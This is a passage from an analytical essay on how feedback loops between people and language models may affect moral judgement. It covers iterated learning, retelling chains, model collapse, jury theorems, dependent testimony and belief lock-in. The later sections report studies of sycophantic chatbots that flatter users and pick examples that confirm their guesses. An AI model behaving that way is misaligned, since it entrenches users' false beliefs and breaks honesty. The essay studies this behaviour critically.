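The theorem is easier to follow with two hypotheses, that the woman owes her father nothing and that she owes him care. Every learner starts by giving the first hypothesis a probability of 20%, then reads a single text that has a 90% chance of stating its writer's real view. The first writer believes she owes him nothing. A learner who reads a text stating that view raises its probability to 69%. But the learner still might not adopt the view, and the text occasionally misstates it, so the first learner has about a 63% chance of adopting it. The chance falls to 43% for the second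 learner, 32% for the third and 20% for the tenth. If she does owe him nothing, the chain has gone from right to mostly wrong, even though every learner followed the rules of probability.

The drift happens because each learner has only one text as evidence and they all share the same bias. More evidence slows the drift, and other changes can alter where it ends. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) states the assumption that all learners share one posterior, meaning that they would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. People and models probably would not, so a loop that alternates between them need not settle on the prior of either. The result also depends on learners choosing at random. If those in the example always chose the more likely hypothesis, the chain would spend half its time on each. If the texts were reliable only 70% of the time, the learners would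 choose the duty of care whatever they read.

Language models have biases that repeated learning could amplify. Every model examined in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) favours heads when asked to predict a coin flip. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites earlier work in which iterated learning gradually amplified subtle biases in models' priors. Guo and colleagues started some chains from ordinary text and others from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. By the tenth generation, both had nearly the same score for how systematically sentence form matched meaning (0.31 and 0.33), as one would expect if the starting point no longer mattered. Guo and colleagues describe the link with Griffiths and Kalish's theorem as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*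 predicts, more hopefully, that learners can settle on well-structured data instead of degrading, but for a much simpler kind of network.

Irregular verbs in Guo and colleagues' English output fell by 42.7% over ten generations. Rare ones such as "wrung" gave way to forms like "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" largely survived. Exceptions to moral rules may be lost in the same way. Most writing about ageing parents says that their children should look after them, and much less of it says when children needn't. A learner biased towards simple rules might extend the duty to people it doesn't apply to, such as a daughter whose father beat her. Nobody has yet shown that this happens to moral rules.

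It is also unclear what a model's moral prior would be. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, every generation started from the same base model, which had learned from a large amount of human writing. A chain that drifts towards such a prior returns to older human opinion. If developers train each model to meet a written standard, as Anthropic does with Claude, that standard would also pull every generation in the same direction. Later models would be less reliable than the first only if these influences were worse than the views they replaced.

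### Chains of retelling

Some researchers study copying by having models retell a text to one another without any training in between. The method resembles the children's game of telephone, and psychologists have used it with people since the 1930s. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) measures how toxic, positive, difficult and long a text is at each retelling, to look for attractors, which are properties that very different starting texts all come to share. In an early chain of 50 retellings in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), the story stayed within a narrow range from the 14th retelling to the 41st, which may have been such an attractor.

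In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains, of 100 steps each, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, a fresh copy of the model received the previous message with an instruction to share the important parts. They repeated each chain 100 times.

Their third study is the most relevant to moral disagreement. The original text described three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data, each with trade-offs. After 100 retellings, an average of 0.91 perspectives remained, and 59% of texts still mentioned a trade-off. Retelling turned views that different people hold into a list of principles or factors, so readers could no longer tell that anybody disagreed. The messages did not become strongly partisan.

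Another study followed four arguments about whether to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family houses, and four about a controversial speaker at a university. Two arguments in each set were of kinds people find persuasive, such as the cost of housing, and two were valid but weaker. When all four were transmitted together, the strong ones kept 25% of their content on average and the weak ones 14%. When each was transmitted alone, strong and weak arguments kept about the same amount. The argument that denser housing reduces emissions kept 34% of its content alone but only 14% alongside the others. Arguments for and against the proposals were preserved equally well, so the chains did not favour one political side overall.

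Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job, each expressing a different emotion. Anger was still the main emotion at the end of 94% of its chains, but moral disgust was at the end of only 4%, and most of the posts that first expressed disgust had become hopeful. After a final step in which the model prepared the message for a human reader, anger remained the main emotion in only 59% of its chains. People found texts from the end of the chains more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them, so readers may not notice what is missing.

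These losses don't reliably predict what would happen in the loop. The instruction to share the important parts is close to a request for a summary, and in the study of factual content the text shrank from 195 words to about 50. A new model learns from a vast number of texts, so one text may supply what another omits. The researchers also counted a perspective as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed some paraphrases. Each emotion had only one post, so disgust may have vanished partly because of how that post was written. The chains do show that a model can drop qualifications and minority considerations without any retraining, so a person who asks for a summary of a moral debate may not see them.

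### Keeping the old text

Developers can accumulate text, adding each generation's text to the existing stock instead of replacing it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, credit Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and Kazdan and colleagues (2025) with showing that degradation stays bounded under accumulation but can grow without limit under replacement.

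The sampling example shows why. Suppose there are 100 texts at first, 70 of which give the right answer, and each generation adds 100 more that copy answers at random from the whole stock. Each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so chance has less and less effect on the share of right answers. That share settles at a value close to 70%, with a standard deviation of less than four percentage points. A view found in a single original text may become rarer, but it cannot vanish, because that text stays in the stock.

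Accumulation helps less against errors that all go in the same direction. If everyone again defers and each model loses 5% of the correct answers, replacement would cut the share of correct texts from 70% to about 42% in ten generations. Accumulation with equal batches would cut it to about 63% in ten generations and 57% in a hundred, a far slower decline that never stops. If some people do judge unaided, accumulation and replacement lead to the same long-run accuracy, because the original texts eventually make up a negligible share of the stock.

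The mathematical guarantees have limits as well. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that accumulation can work, but Turgeman and Tirer point out that for a fixed sample size the guarantee covers only a limited number of generations. Turgeman and Tirer therefore ask what happens if new human data keep arriving, mixed with generated data that nobody can tell apart from them. Their data follow a bell curve in one or more dimensions, and each generation estimates its centre and spread from everything collected so far. They prove that the estimates converge on the truth if, and only if, the following sum over all generations t is infinite:

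Σ (1 − α_t) × n_t / N_{t+1}.

Here α_t is the share of the new batch that the model generated, n_t is the size of the batch, and N_{t+1} is the size of the stock including that batch. Each term is thus the fraction of the whole stock that is newly added real data.

Any constant share of real data is enough for convergence, even 1% of every batch. The share can also shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a real share proportional to 1/log t satisfies the condition, but one proportional to 1/√t does not. Convergence can take a very long time, though. If the model generates less than half of each batch, the estimate of the centre improves about as fast as with real data alone. Above one half, improvement slows as the generated share rises.

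This result has two limits when applied to moral reliability. The real data must come from a source the model has not influenced, which rules out the woman's forum post. The estimates also approach only what people think, which may be wrong. If 70% of people judge a question correctly, even a model that recovered human opinion perfectly would be no more than 70% reliable on it.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, identify a loss that more data may not repair. In many statistical problems, researchers first discard variables that look irrelevant and then fit a model to the rest. If they judge relevance using an earlier model's answers, they may discard a variable that matters, and no later model restricted to the remaining variables can recover what was lost. Accumulating data avoids this only if the combined data still rank the relevant variables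 above the others. If the ranking has reversed, a larger sample only estimates the wrong ranking more precisely.

Zhang and Chen tested this on gene data, but moral advice could go wrong in a similar way. If early models treated a father's remorse as irrelevant to what his daughter owes him, people who deferred to them would stop mentioning it, and later developers would find little evidence in the new text that it mattered. The comparison is loose, because language models do not formally discard variables and remorse would still appear in older texts.

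### Whether rare moral views are worth keeping

Research on collapse measures how far later models depart from the original data. When the data are a good guide to what is correct, any departure is a loss. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) gives an example from her earlier work on machine translation, where *présidentes*, the French word for female presidents, disappeared under repeated training. The word was rare but correct, and she objects that models discard such forms without distinguishing them from noise.

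It is much harder to tell which rare views deserve to survive when the views are moral. Opposition to slavery was once rare, and a process that removed every rare opinion would have removed it. The same process would now remove the view that a father may kill a daughter who has dishonoured the family, which is rare in most present-day writing.

Losing rare answers could even improve reliability. Suppose that each of 100 moral questions has a common answer in 99% of texts and a rare one in 1%, and that the rare answer is correct for ten of them. A model that reproduces these proportions is right 89.2% of the time, while a model that has lost every rare answer is right 90% of the time. But texts no longer contain the right answer to those ten questions, and this loss does not lower moral reliability until somebody would have used one of the lost answers to change other people's minds.

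The decay view therefore needs a reason to think that copying spoils correct judgements more often than it removes mistakes, or, in the formula, that e is greater than zero. The best reason is the loss of qualifications. Many plausible moral judgements are conditional. One example is the judgement that the woman owes her father nothing unless he has nobody else and she can help him safely. Dropping the condition turns a defensible judgement into one that is wrong in some cases. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that hedged statements were among the first things lost in their factual chains, often while the claim they qualified survived.

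But some qualifications are excuses, and a rule is better without them. People once commonly added "unless he deserves it" to "Never hit a child", and a process that strips out conditions would remove that too. No experiment described here scored moral answers for correctness over successive generations, so the value of e, and even whether it is positive, remains unknown.

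## The view that agreement stops being evidence

Even if people and models stayed as reliable about morality as they were at the start, copying each other could make their agreement weaker evidence. When many people say that a woman owes her abusive father nothing, a listener normally treats their agreement as a reason to believe it. That reason weakens as more of them get their answer from the same models.

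### Why numbers normally count

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting a majority, his jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the theorem as applying to a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. If every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members vote independently, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

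If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. On average about 61 of the 101 judges will be right, and only an unusual run of errors would bring that number below 51.

The theorem needs a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem does not require moral facts to exist apart from human beings. A standard that a society constructed for itself would be enough, provided it existed before the vote. But if the right answer were whatever the majority ended up saying, the majority could never be wrong, so the loop could never mislead it.

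Independence is also a stronger condition than it may seem. People who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. If one of them is right, the shared evidence was probably good, which makes it more likely that the others are right too. Moral opinion has always had common causes of this kind, including parents, churches and newspapers, so people's moral opinions were not fully independent even before the loop. The important question is how much a widely shared AI adviser adds to this dependence.

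### One adviser for 101 judges

Suppose the 101 judges can now consult a single AI model. Each has a 50% chance of adopting its answer and otherwise judges alone. The model is right on 60% of questions and gives every judge the same answer to a given question. Boland and colleagues proposed a jury model of this type in 1989, in which each other juror copies an opinion leader with some probability.

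Each judge is still right 60% of the time, since the model is exactly as reliable as the judge. But when the model is right, each judge has an 80% chance of being right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), and the majority is almost certain to be right. When the model is wrong, only those who judge alone can be right, so each judge's chance drops to 30% and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The majority is therefore right about as often as the model, which is 60% of the time, down from 98%.

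The conflict is sharper with a better model. If the model is right 80% of the time, each judge's reliability rises from 60% to 70%, while the majority's falls from 98% to about 80%. Each judge has a good reason to consult the model, but doing so makes the group's verdict less reliable. With half the judges following it, the model would have to be right about 98% of the time to leave the majority as reliable as before.

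| Chance of following the model | Each judge, 60% model | Majority, 60% model | Each judge, 80% model | Majority, 80% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 60% | 91% | 62% | 96% |
| 25% | 60% | 66% | 65% | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

*Chance of a correct verdict from 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time when they judge alone.*

Most of the harm comes as the share of judges who follow the model rises from 10% to 25%. When the model is wrong, the majority can still be right if few enough judges follow it. In a very large group, the limit is one follower in every six judges. The other five-sixths judge alone and are right 60% of the time, so their correct votes make up exactly half of the total.

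Adding judges does not help once many of them follow the model. If half follow a model that is right 60% of the time, a majority of five judges is right about 63% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann that reaches a similar conclusion. Under its assumptions, as a group grows, its reliability approaches the chance that its members' shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the chance that they point neither way. In the example, the shared circumstance is the model's answer.

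The judges still have their own knowledge. If an observer counted only the votes of 51 people who had judged alone, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. But a developer cannot tell posts like the woman's from posts by people who judged alone.

The number of advisers also matters a great deal. Suppose the judges divide into ten equal groups, each with its own adviser, and the ten advisers make their mistakes independently. If each adviser is right 60% of the time and half of each group follows its adviser, the majority is right about 87% of the time. A country where every village defers to its own priest could therefore reach better verdicts than one where everybody asks the same model, even if each priest is right no more often than the model.

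Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) describe a related risk that they call algorithmic monoculture. When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, society may be worse off even though the algorithm makes each of them more accurate. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno extend this idea to a "monoculture of advice". People who judge independently therefore do work that largely benefits others. Dellsén makes a similar, partly altruistic argument for thinking for oneself. When experts do so, their consensus becomes more reliable, which helps the laypeople who depend on it.

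But independence does not always help. If people who judge alone are right only 40% of the time, an independent majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. If half of them instead follow a model that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 60% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who are usually right can be usually wrong about some kinds of question, for instance when the evidence is misleading. In a society where nearly everybody thinks that children owe their parents obedience whatever the parents do, independent votes would mostly repeat that error. The worry about lost independence therefore applies to questions that people judging alone usually get right, and it may be hard to know which those are.

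Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of opinion leaders does not easily rule independence either in or out. To judge whether people are independent, one has to know how they use what an influential adviser tells them.

### What a follower's opinion is worth

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether the number of supporters each has should matter. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The number of followers who agree with him seems to add no evidence beyond his own word, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when another person repeats it.

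Goldman supports this with a calculation. An opinion is evidence for a claim to the extent that the person is more likely to hold it if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is the number by which a listener should multiply her odds. If X and Y both believe a claim H, the ratio for their joint opinion is

When X and Y both believe H, the likelihood ratio for H is [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)].

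The first fraction is the value of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, Y is certain to agree whether H is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. Someone who follows X only 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing if they are as likely to follow X on false claims as on true ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

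An adviser who is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true, has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A listener who starts with even odds should become 60% confident after hearing the adviser. Ten independent, equally reliable opinions would make her about 98% confident, but if nine of the ten people only repeat the first, she should stay at 60%. Three people who judged alone should outweigh a thousand who repeat a model's opposite answer. The three have a combined ratio of about 3.4 and the thousand have a ratio of 1.5, so the listener should be 69% confident that the three are right. Goldman draws the same conclusion about scientific disputes, where a smaller group can deserve more trust if its members are more reliable and more independent.

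The conclusion depends on knowing who is following whom. A listener who doesn't know that the thousand consulted an AI model will count each of them as separate evidence and become far too confident. This mistake is central to Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his reply with a weather forecaster. People who accept her forecasts may know little about the weather but still be good judges of forecasters, because they know her record. When sensible people defer to her, a newcomer gains evidence that the forecaster is worth listening to, and therefore some evidence that her forecast for tomorrow is right.

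The reply is sound for weather forecasts but much weaker for moral advice, which nobody can check against the next day's weather or, as with HealthBot-X, an antibody test. A woman who turns her father away on a model's advice may also have chosen that model because it came with her phone or helped her with a tax form. A model's popularity is evidence of its moral reliability only if people would trust a model less when it gave bad moral advice, and some users may prefer one that tells them what they hoped to hear.

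Even when followers judge the source well, their judgement should count only once as evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates this with a logic exam. Chad sits near Beth, judges that she is good at logic, and copies her answer. His good opinion of Beth is some evidence that her answer is right, but it would be equally good evidence if he had fallen ill and missed the exam. Likewise, if a million careful people trust a model, their trust is some evidence about the model. Once a listener has taken that trust into account, hearing those people repeat the model's answer about abusive parents gives her no further reason to believe it.

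Jennifer Lackey, whose example of the creationist teacher appeared earlier, also criticises the principle. As Barnett reports her argument, she distinguishes parroting a source from depending on it autonomously, which means assessing its reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the new belief with what one already thinks. Lackey holds that an autonomous person's agreement adds support even if their belief rests entirely on the source.

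Barnett accepts many of her verdicts but explains them by what an observer could have predicted. Two opinions are completely dependent if someone who knew the first could have been certain in advance that the second would match it. Suppose Chad looks over each answer he has copied from Beth but never changes one. His checking makes no difference, so his agreement provides no evidence. If he would have caught half of her mistakes, his agreement provides some evidence, because he might have disagreed. Goldman also counts a second person's view as partly independent if she considered objections that the first person never thought of and found that they failed.

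The same test applies to a person who checks AI advice before repeating it. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a user accepts all its correct answers and notices half of its mistakes. Of every 100 answers, she passes on 60 that are right and 20 that are wrong, so an answer she repeats has a 75% chance of being correct. If a second and a third user also accept all the correct answers, and each catches half of the mistakes that the earlier users missed, an answer that two users repeat has an 86% chance of being correct, and one that all three repeat has a 92% chance.

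When a model argues well for a wrong answer, the same argument may persuade every user who checks it. If every user misses the same half of the mistakes, the chance that an answer they all accept is right stays at 75%, however many users check it. Lackey is right that a thoughtful user's agreement can be evidence, but each additional thoughtful user's agreement may add less than the first.

### When two models agree

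A careful user might ask a second model from another company. Neither model has copied the other, so Goldman's guru seems a poor comparison. Barnett describes a case that fits better, in which people determine the sex of chickens by looking at them. Millions of them judge by how the chicken struts, and Dawn alone judges by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely. Even if the millions discovered their method separately and never met, anyone could have predicted that they would agree, so their judgments count as one.

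Two models that learned from much the same web pages and books are in a similar position, though only partly, because companies also train their models on different examples and towards different standards. Still, occasional disagreement does not prove much independence. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six, and otherwise copies her. Someone who already knows Beth's answer learns nothing from Chad's except how the die fell. Chatbots' answers also vary by chance, so some of the differences between two models may be no more informative than the die.

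Agreement between two models is weaker evidence the more often they are wrong together. Two models might each be right on 60% of a set of questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, they agree on 52% of the questions, and they are right 69% of the time when they agree. If they instead agree on 90% of the questions, both are right on 55% and both are wrong on 35%. An answer they share then has a 61% chance of being right, barely better than the 60% for one model alone.

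But two models that were each right 95% of the time could also agree on 90% of questions, and in that case they would never be wrong together. We would therefore expect a high rate of agreement if both models were excellent, but also if both repeated the same errors. Telling these cases apart requires a way to score the answers. Factual questions often have an answer key, but people who disagree about abusive parents would also disagree about which answers to mark correct.

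Jack Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who are independent because each decides autonomously from experts who are independent because they have different perspectives. Both kinds of independence make mistaken consensus less likely by allowing a greater variety of criticism. Rival companies may develop their models separately and still give them nearly the same perspective. A nurse who has looked after violent parents has an unusual perspective, but others don't benefit from it if she simply repeats what a model told her.

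Agreement between models and people can also become weaker evidence. A developer may test a new model by comparing its moral answers with those of paid raters. In 2019 a close match would have shown that the model had learned something about human judgement. If the raters have since taken many of their views from earlier models, a close match partly shows that the new model resembles the old ones. The raters' answers may be correct, but their agreement with the model is weaker evidence of that. Any remedy would have to restore independence among the raters.

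### Whether people and models are converging

Most of the direct evidence of convergence concerns language. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies that found less variety in style, vocabulary and meaning in text from language models than in human writing. Model-written college application essays resembled those of affluent applicants and differed less from one another than human-written essays did. Style has also become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. Training models on people's preferences makes their answers more helpful but also tends to make them less varied.

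Some of the research bears more directly on moral opinion. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that models mainly reproduce mainstream or socially approved views, often those of wealthy Western societies. When asked to speak for a particular group, a model may give only the group's average opinion or a stereotype of it. Advice from such a model could lead many people to the same verdict. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies, including one by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which AI assistance made each person's work better or more original but made different people's work more alike. They say researchers have not yet studied the full loop, in which the more uniform work becomes training data for the next models.

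However, Sourati and colleagues also cite work in which a model could express a wider range of perspectives than any one person, though perhaps not as wide as a real group's. A woman who knows only her family's opinion about her father might therefore hear more views from a chatbot than from her relatives. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can show people alternatives they would not otherwise consider. They expect less convergence if people phrase their questions in different ways, use models from different cultures or distrust algorithms. They expect more convergence if a few companies supply most of the advice and their models give similar answers.

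They also list personalisation among the things that could weaken convergence. Personalisation could preserve disagreement, but not necessarily independent evidence. If a model tells each user what she already believes, opinions stay as varied as before, but each user may wrongly think she has a second source for her opinion.

None of these studies measured whether people make the same moral mistakes, and similar wording is a poor guide to whether they do. Two people can both advise a daughter to "set healthy boundaries" with her father, one meaning that she should cut off all contact and the other that she should visit him on Sundays. People can also express the same mistaken verdict in different words. Writing style and moral views could therefore each become more uniform without the other doing so.

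Even convergence in verdicts need not mean shared error, because people may agree more when more of them have found the right answer. The narrower prediction from the shared-adviser example is that people who consult the same model will tend to be wrong about the same questions. A fair test would compare them with people who had not consulted it, using questions whose answers the researchers had some independent reason to trust.

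Convergence also affects how secure a moral belief appears. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) discusses the philosopher Sarah McGrath's argument that disagreement over a controversial moral belief threatens a person's claim to know it. McGrath counts a belief as controversial if it is denied by someone you have no more reason to think mistaken than yourself. The belief that the woman owes her father nothing is controversial in this sense today. If the people who now deny it all ask a model and change their minds, it will stop being controversial, although nobody will have answered their reasons for denying it.

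## The view that false moral beliefs become fixed

Counting repeated opinions as separate evidence makes people overconfident, and Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that this will eventually lead a whole population to converge on false beliefs. They call the outcome lock-in, meaning that one belief dominates a population and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. Lock-in can happen even when the AI model reports people's views perfectly and people reason correctly from the evidence they think they have.

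### How the double-counting works

Qiu and colleagues describe a group of people and one AI model, all trying to estimate an unknown number. In the running example, the number could be how much care a child owes an abusive parent, from 0 for none to 100 for as much as any child owes any parent. Suppose for now that there is a correct figure and that people's experience gives them some evidence about it. The process has five steps:

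1. Each person keeps gathering evidence of her own. Every observation is noisy, but observations are right on average, and one person's errors have nothing to do with another's.
2. She tells the AI model her best estimate and how sure she is of it, which depends on how much evidence she thinks she has.
3. The AI model pools everyone's estimates, giving more weight to people who are surer, and tells everyone the result.
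4. Each person combines this answer with her own evidence, as if none of it had come from her.
5. She tells the AI model her new and more confident estimate, and the process starts again.

The mistake happens in the fourth step and is tiny at first. In a group of 100, each person contributes only a hundredth of the AI model's first answer, and the rest is new to them. But the model's next answer also includes its first one, which all 100 people have already taken into account. They count it again and report it back to the model.

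Qiu and colleagues think real people and companies make the same mistake. Users tend to see a language model as an objective third party, and developers treat people's preferences as an independent source of truth, even though earlier models may have influenced those preferences.

### The threshold

Two numbers describe how much the people and the AI model trust each other. The AI model gives each person's evidence a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI model's evidence a weight of λ2. A weight of 1 treats the other's evidence as equal to one's own, a weight of 0.1 discounts it to a tenth, and a weight above 1 ranks it higher than one's own. N counts the people and the AI model together, so there are N − 1 people. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group locks in if

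(N − 1)λ1λ2 > 1

and that everyone converges on the truth otherwise.

Suppose 100 people have one observation each and both weights are 0.1. The AI model treats its pooled answer as worth 100 × 0.1 = 10 observations. Each person counts a tenth of that, which adds one observation to the one she already had. The product, 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, is exactly 1, which is the threshold. If people raise λ2 to 0.2, each observation comes back as two, then four, then eight. If they lower it to 0.05, each comes back as a half, then a quarter, and so on, and these amounts never add up to more than one extra observation.

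A simplified version of the equations shows how confidence grows. Each of 100 people makes one new observation per turn, and the AI model makes none.

| Turn | Observations the whole group has made | Product of 0.5 | Product of 1 | Product of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 500 | 8 | 15 | 57 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 18 | 55 | 2,036 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 38 | 210 | 2,097,130 |

*How many observations each person thinks her estimate rests on.*

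With a product of 2, each person is as confident by the tenth turn as if she had 2,036 observations, although the whole group has made only 1,000. This overconfidence matters more because her estimate does not keep improving. Early evidence has been round the loop most often, so it counts the most. About half of the final estimate comes from the first turn's observations and a quarter from the second's. All observations after the tenth turn together contribute about 0.1%.

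Qiu and colleagues ran their full equations 15 times at each of three settings. The group approached the truth when the product was 0.9, tended towards the truth but became overconfident when it was 1, and settled on a false value every time when it was 1.1. They also prove that lock-in can occur when people differ in how much they trust the AI model and when their trust slowly changes, as long as the total stays above the threshold.

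### How wrong the fixed belief would be

The proof counts a belief as false if it is not exactly right, so a fixed belief could be false and still very accurate. Suppose the correct figure for the abused child is 10 out of 100, and single observations typically miss it by 20 points. The average of 100 people's observations typically misses by 2 points. In the simplified version with a product of 2, the group settles on an estimate that typically misses by about 1 point. It might believe forever, with far more confidence than the evidence justifies, that the figure is 11, but few people would consider that error a moral disaster.

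The error is much larger if the early evidence is misleading and only later evidence is good. Suppose that for ten turns everyone's experience points to 80, because they have only heard from families in which children cared for their parents whatever had happened. From the eleventh turn, people start hearing from adults who grew up with violent parents, and the evidence points to 10. People who averaged all their evidence would be at 10.7 after a thousand turns. With a product of 2, the group would still be at 79.9.

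Lock-in would therefore do the most harm to a society whose moral evidence was improving. It would make little difference to a society whose evidence was good from the start, or to one whose evidence stayed bad.

The equations also allow people to recover. If they trust the AI model less after ten turns, so that the product falls from 2 to 0.5, the old inflated belief makes up only about 5% of their estimate ten turns later. They can recover because each person keeps a separate record of their own evidence, which the AI model's answers never change. The model of lock-in is more optimistic than it looks in this respect, because real people rarely keep such a record. A woman who accepted a chatbot's view of her father a year ago may no longer know which of her reasons were her own, and she cannot return to what she would have thought without the chatbot.

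### Trust in a growing crowd

Because the threshold depends on the number of people, even slight trust seems enough to cause lock-in when the population is large. With a million users and λ1 at 0.1, lock-in would follow unless each user discounted the AI model's answers by a factor of 100,000. That result is hard to believe. Qiu and colleagues concede that the condition need not hold for very large groups, since people trust each member of a group less as the group grows. They note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

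Lock-in depends on whether the AI model adds up people's evidence or averages it. If it averages, λ1 falls in proportion to the number of users, and the product is λ2. The group then locks in only if people give the AI model's evidence more weight than their own. It is unclear which assumption fits language models better. A model trained on a million posts saying that the woman owes her father nothing will probably repeat that view, but it won't necessarily express a hundred times more confidence than one trained on ten thousand. A single user and a personalised model could also lock in, but only if the two weights multiplied to more than 1, so at least one of them would have to give the other's evidence more weight than its own.

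*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* shows what can happen when trust is limited in this way. In its model, each person divides a fixed amount of trust among her acquaintances and an AI system, and she gets her own evidence only at the start. Beliefs settle on a weighted average of people's initial opinions, so they cannot grow ever more extreme, but the average can be wrong because some people's evidence counts for too much. For instance, when a majority group talks mostly among itself, its opinions already have more influence than its numbers justify, and an AI system that learns from current opinion can increase that influence.

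The harm depends on how fast the system relearns. If it updates quickly, almost no way of weighting its training data reliably improves on having no AI across a range of social networks and patterns of use, though some weightings do if it updates slowly enough. A false belief can therefore become fixed in a population even if nobody becomes overconfident.

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) describes another threshold, this one for the amount of error in circulation instead of people's confidence. In its model, people pick up errors from each other and from an AI system, and remove some of them by checking or forgetting. The system then retrains partly on what remains. Suppose people get 30% of their information from AI and remove a tenth of the errors in each period. According to the paper's equations, errors die out unless resharing or platforms' ranking algorithms amplify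 what passes through human networks by a factor of more than about 1.16. With a factor of 1.2, errors grow without limit, but filtering out about a tenth of the AI system's errors would stop the growth.

In their model, retraining alone never makes errors grow out of control; something else has to magnify them. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the AI system magnifies errors by adding up everyone's confidence. The case for lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether real feedback loops contain such an amplifier, which neither paper measures.

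### Users who suspect an echo

People might avoid the double-counting if they knew about it. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, tests this in a simpler setting, where the chatbot echoes one person's views instead of a population's.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who tells a chatbot her hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it. If she takes them for a fair sample of the world, each one makes her surer, although none carries any information about whether she is right. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, beliefs do not move towards the truth. For example, if 100 daughters talk to such a chatbot, 70 might start out leaning towards the view that they owe their fathers nothing, and 30 towards the view that they owe them care. After long conversations,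 the split will still be about 70 to 30, but all of them will be nearly certain. Flattery alone therefore entrenches disagreements, and for one belief to take over, the chatbot must also pool what people tell it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people, who tried to discover a rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, an AI agent built on GPT-5.1 showed them more sets of numbers that obeyed the rule. When the sets were random, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the researchers told the agent to pick sets that fitted each person's guess, 8.4% did, and when they gave it no instructions about which sets to show, 5.9% did. Batista and Griffiths report that the uninstructed agent also raised people's confidence about as much as agents told to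 be agreeable. The task took about five minutes and had a definite answer, so it is quite different from a woman's worries about her father. But it does show that people can fail to notice when an ordinary chatbot's examples merely reflect their own guess.

Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them helps only partly, according to simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). The simulated user updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. If the chatbot always flatters her and she doesn't suspect it, she has a 50% chance of becoming at least 99% sure of something false. A user who knows the chatbot may be flattering her, and tries to estimate how often, goes wrong less often. But she remains vulnerable even if the chatbot tells her only true things,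 because it can choose which ones to mention. Kleiman-Weiner also co-wrote the lock-in paper, so the two papers are not fully independent, although the new simulations test an assumption that the older model did not.

An echo that comes through training data may be harder to spot than flattery, because a model that repeats the opinion of the whole population will often contradict the individual user. A user who has just lost an argument with the model is unlikely to suspect that it is repeating a common opinion.

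### Evidence about a moral question

The model of lock-in also assumes that people keep receiving their own evidence. The meaning of this is clear for a factual question, such as the distance to the Moon, but it is much less clear what would count as an observation of how much a daughter owes her abusive father.

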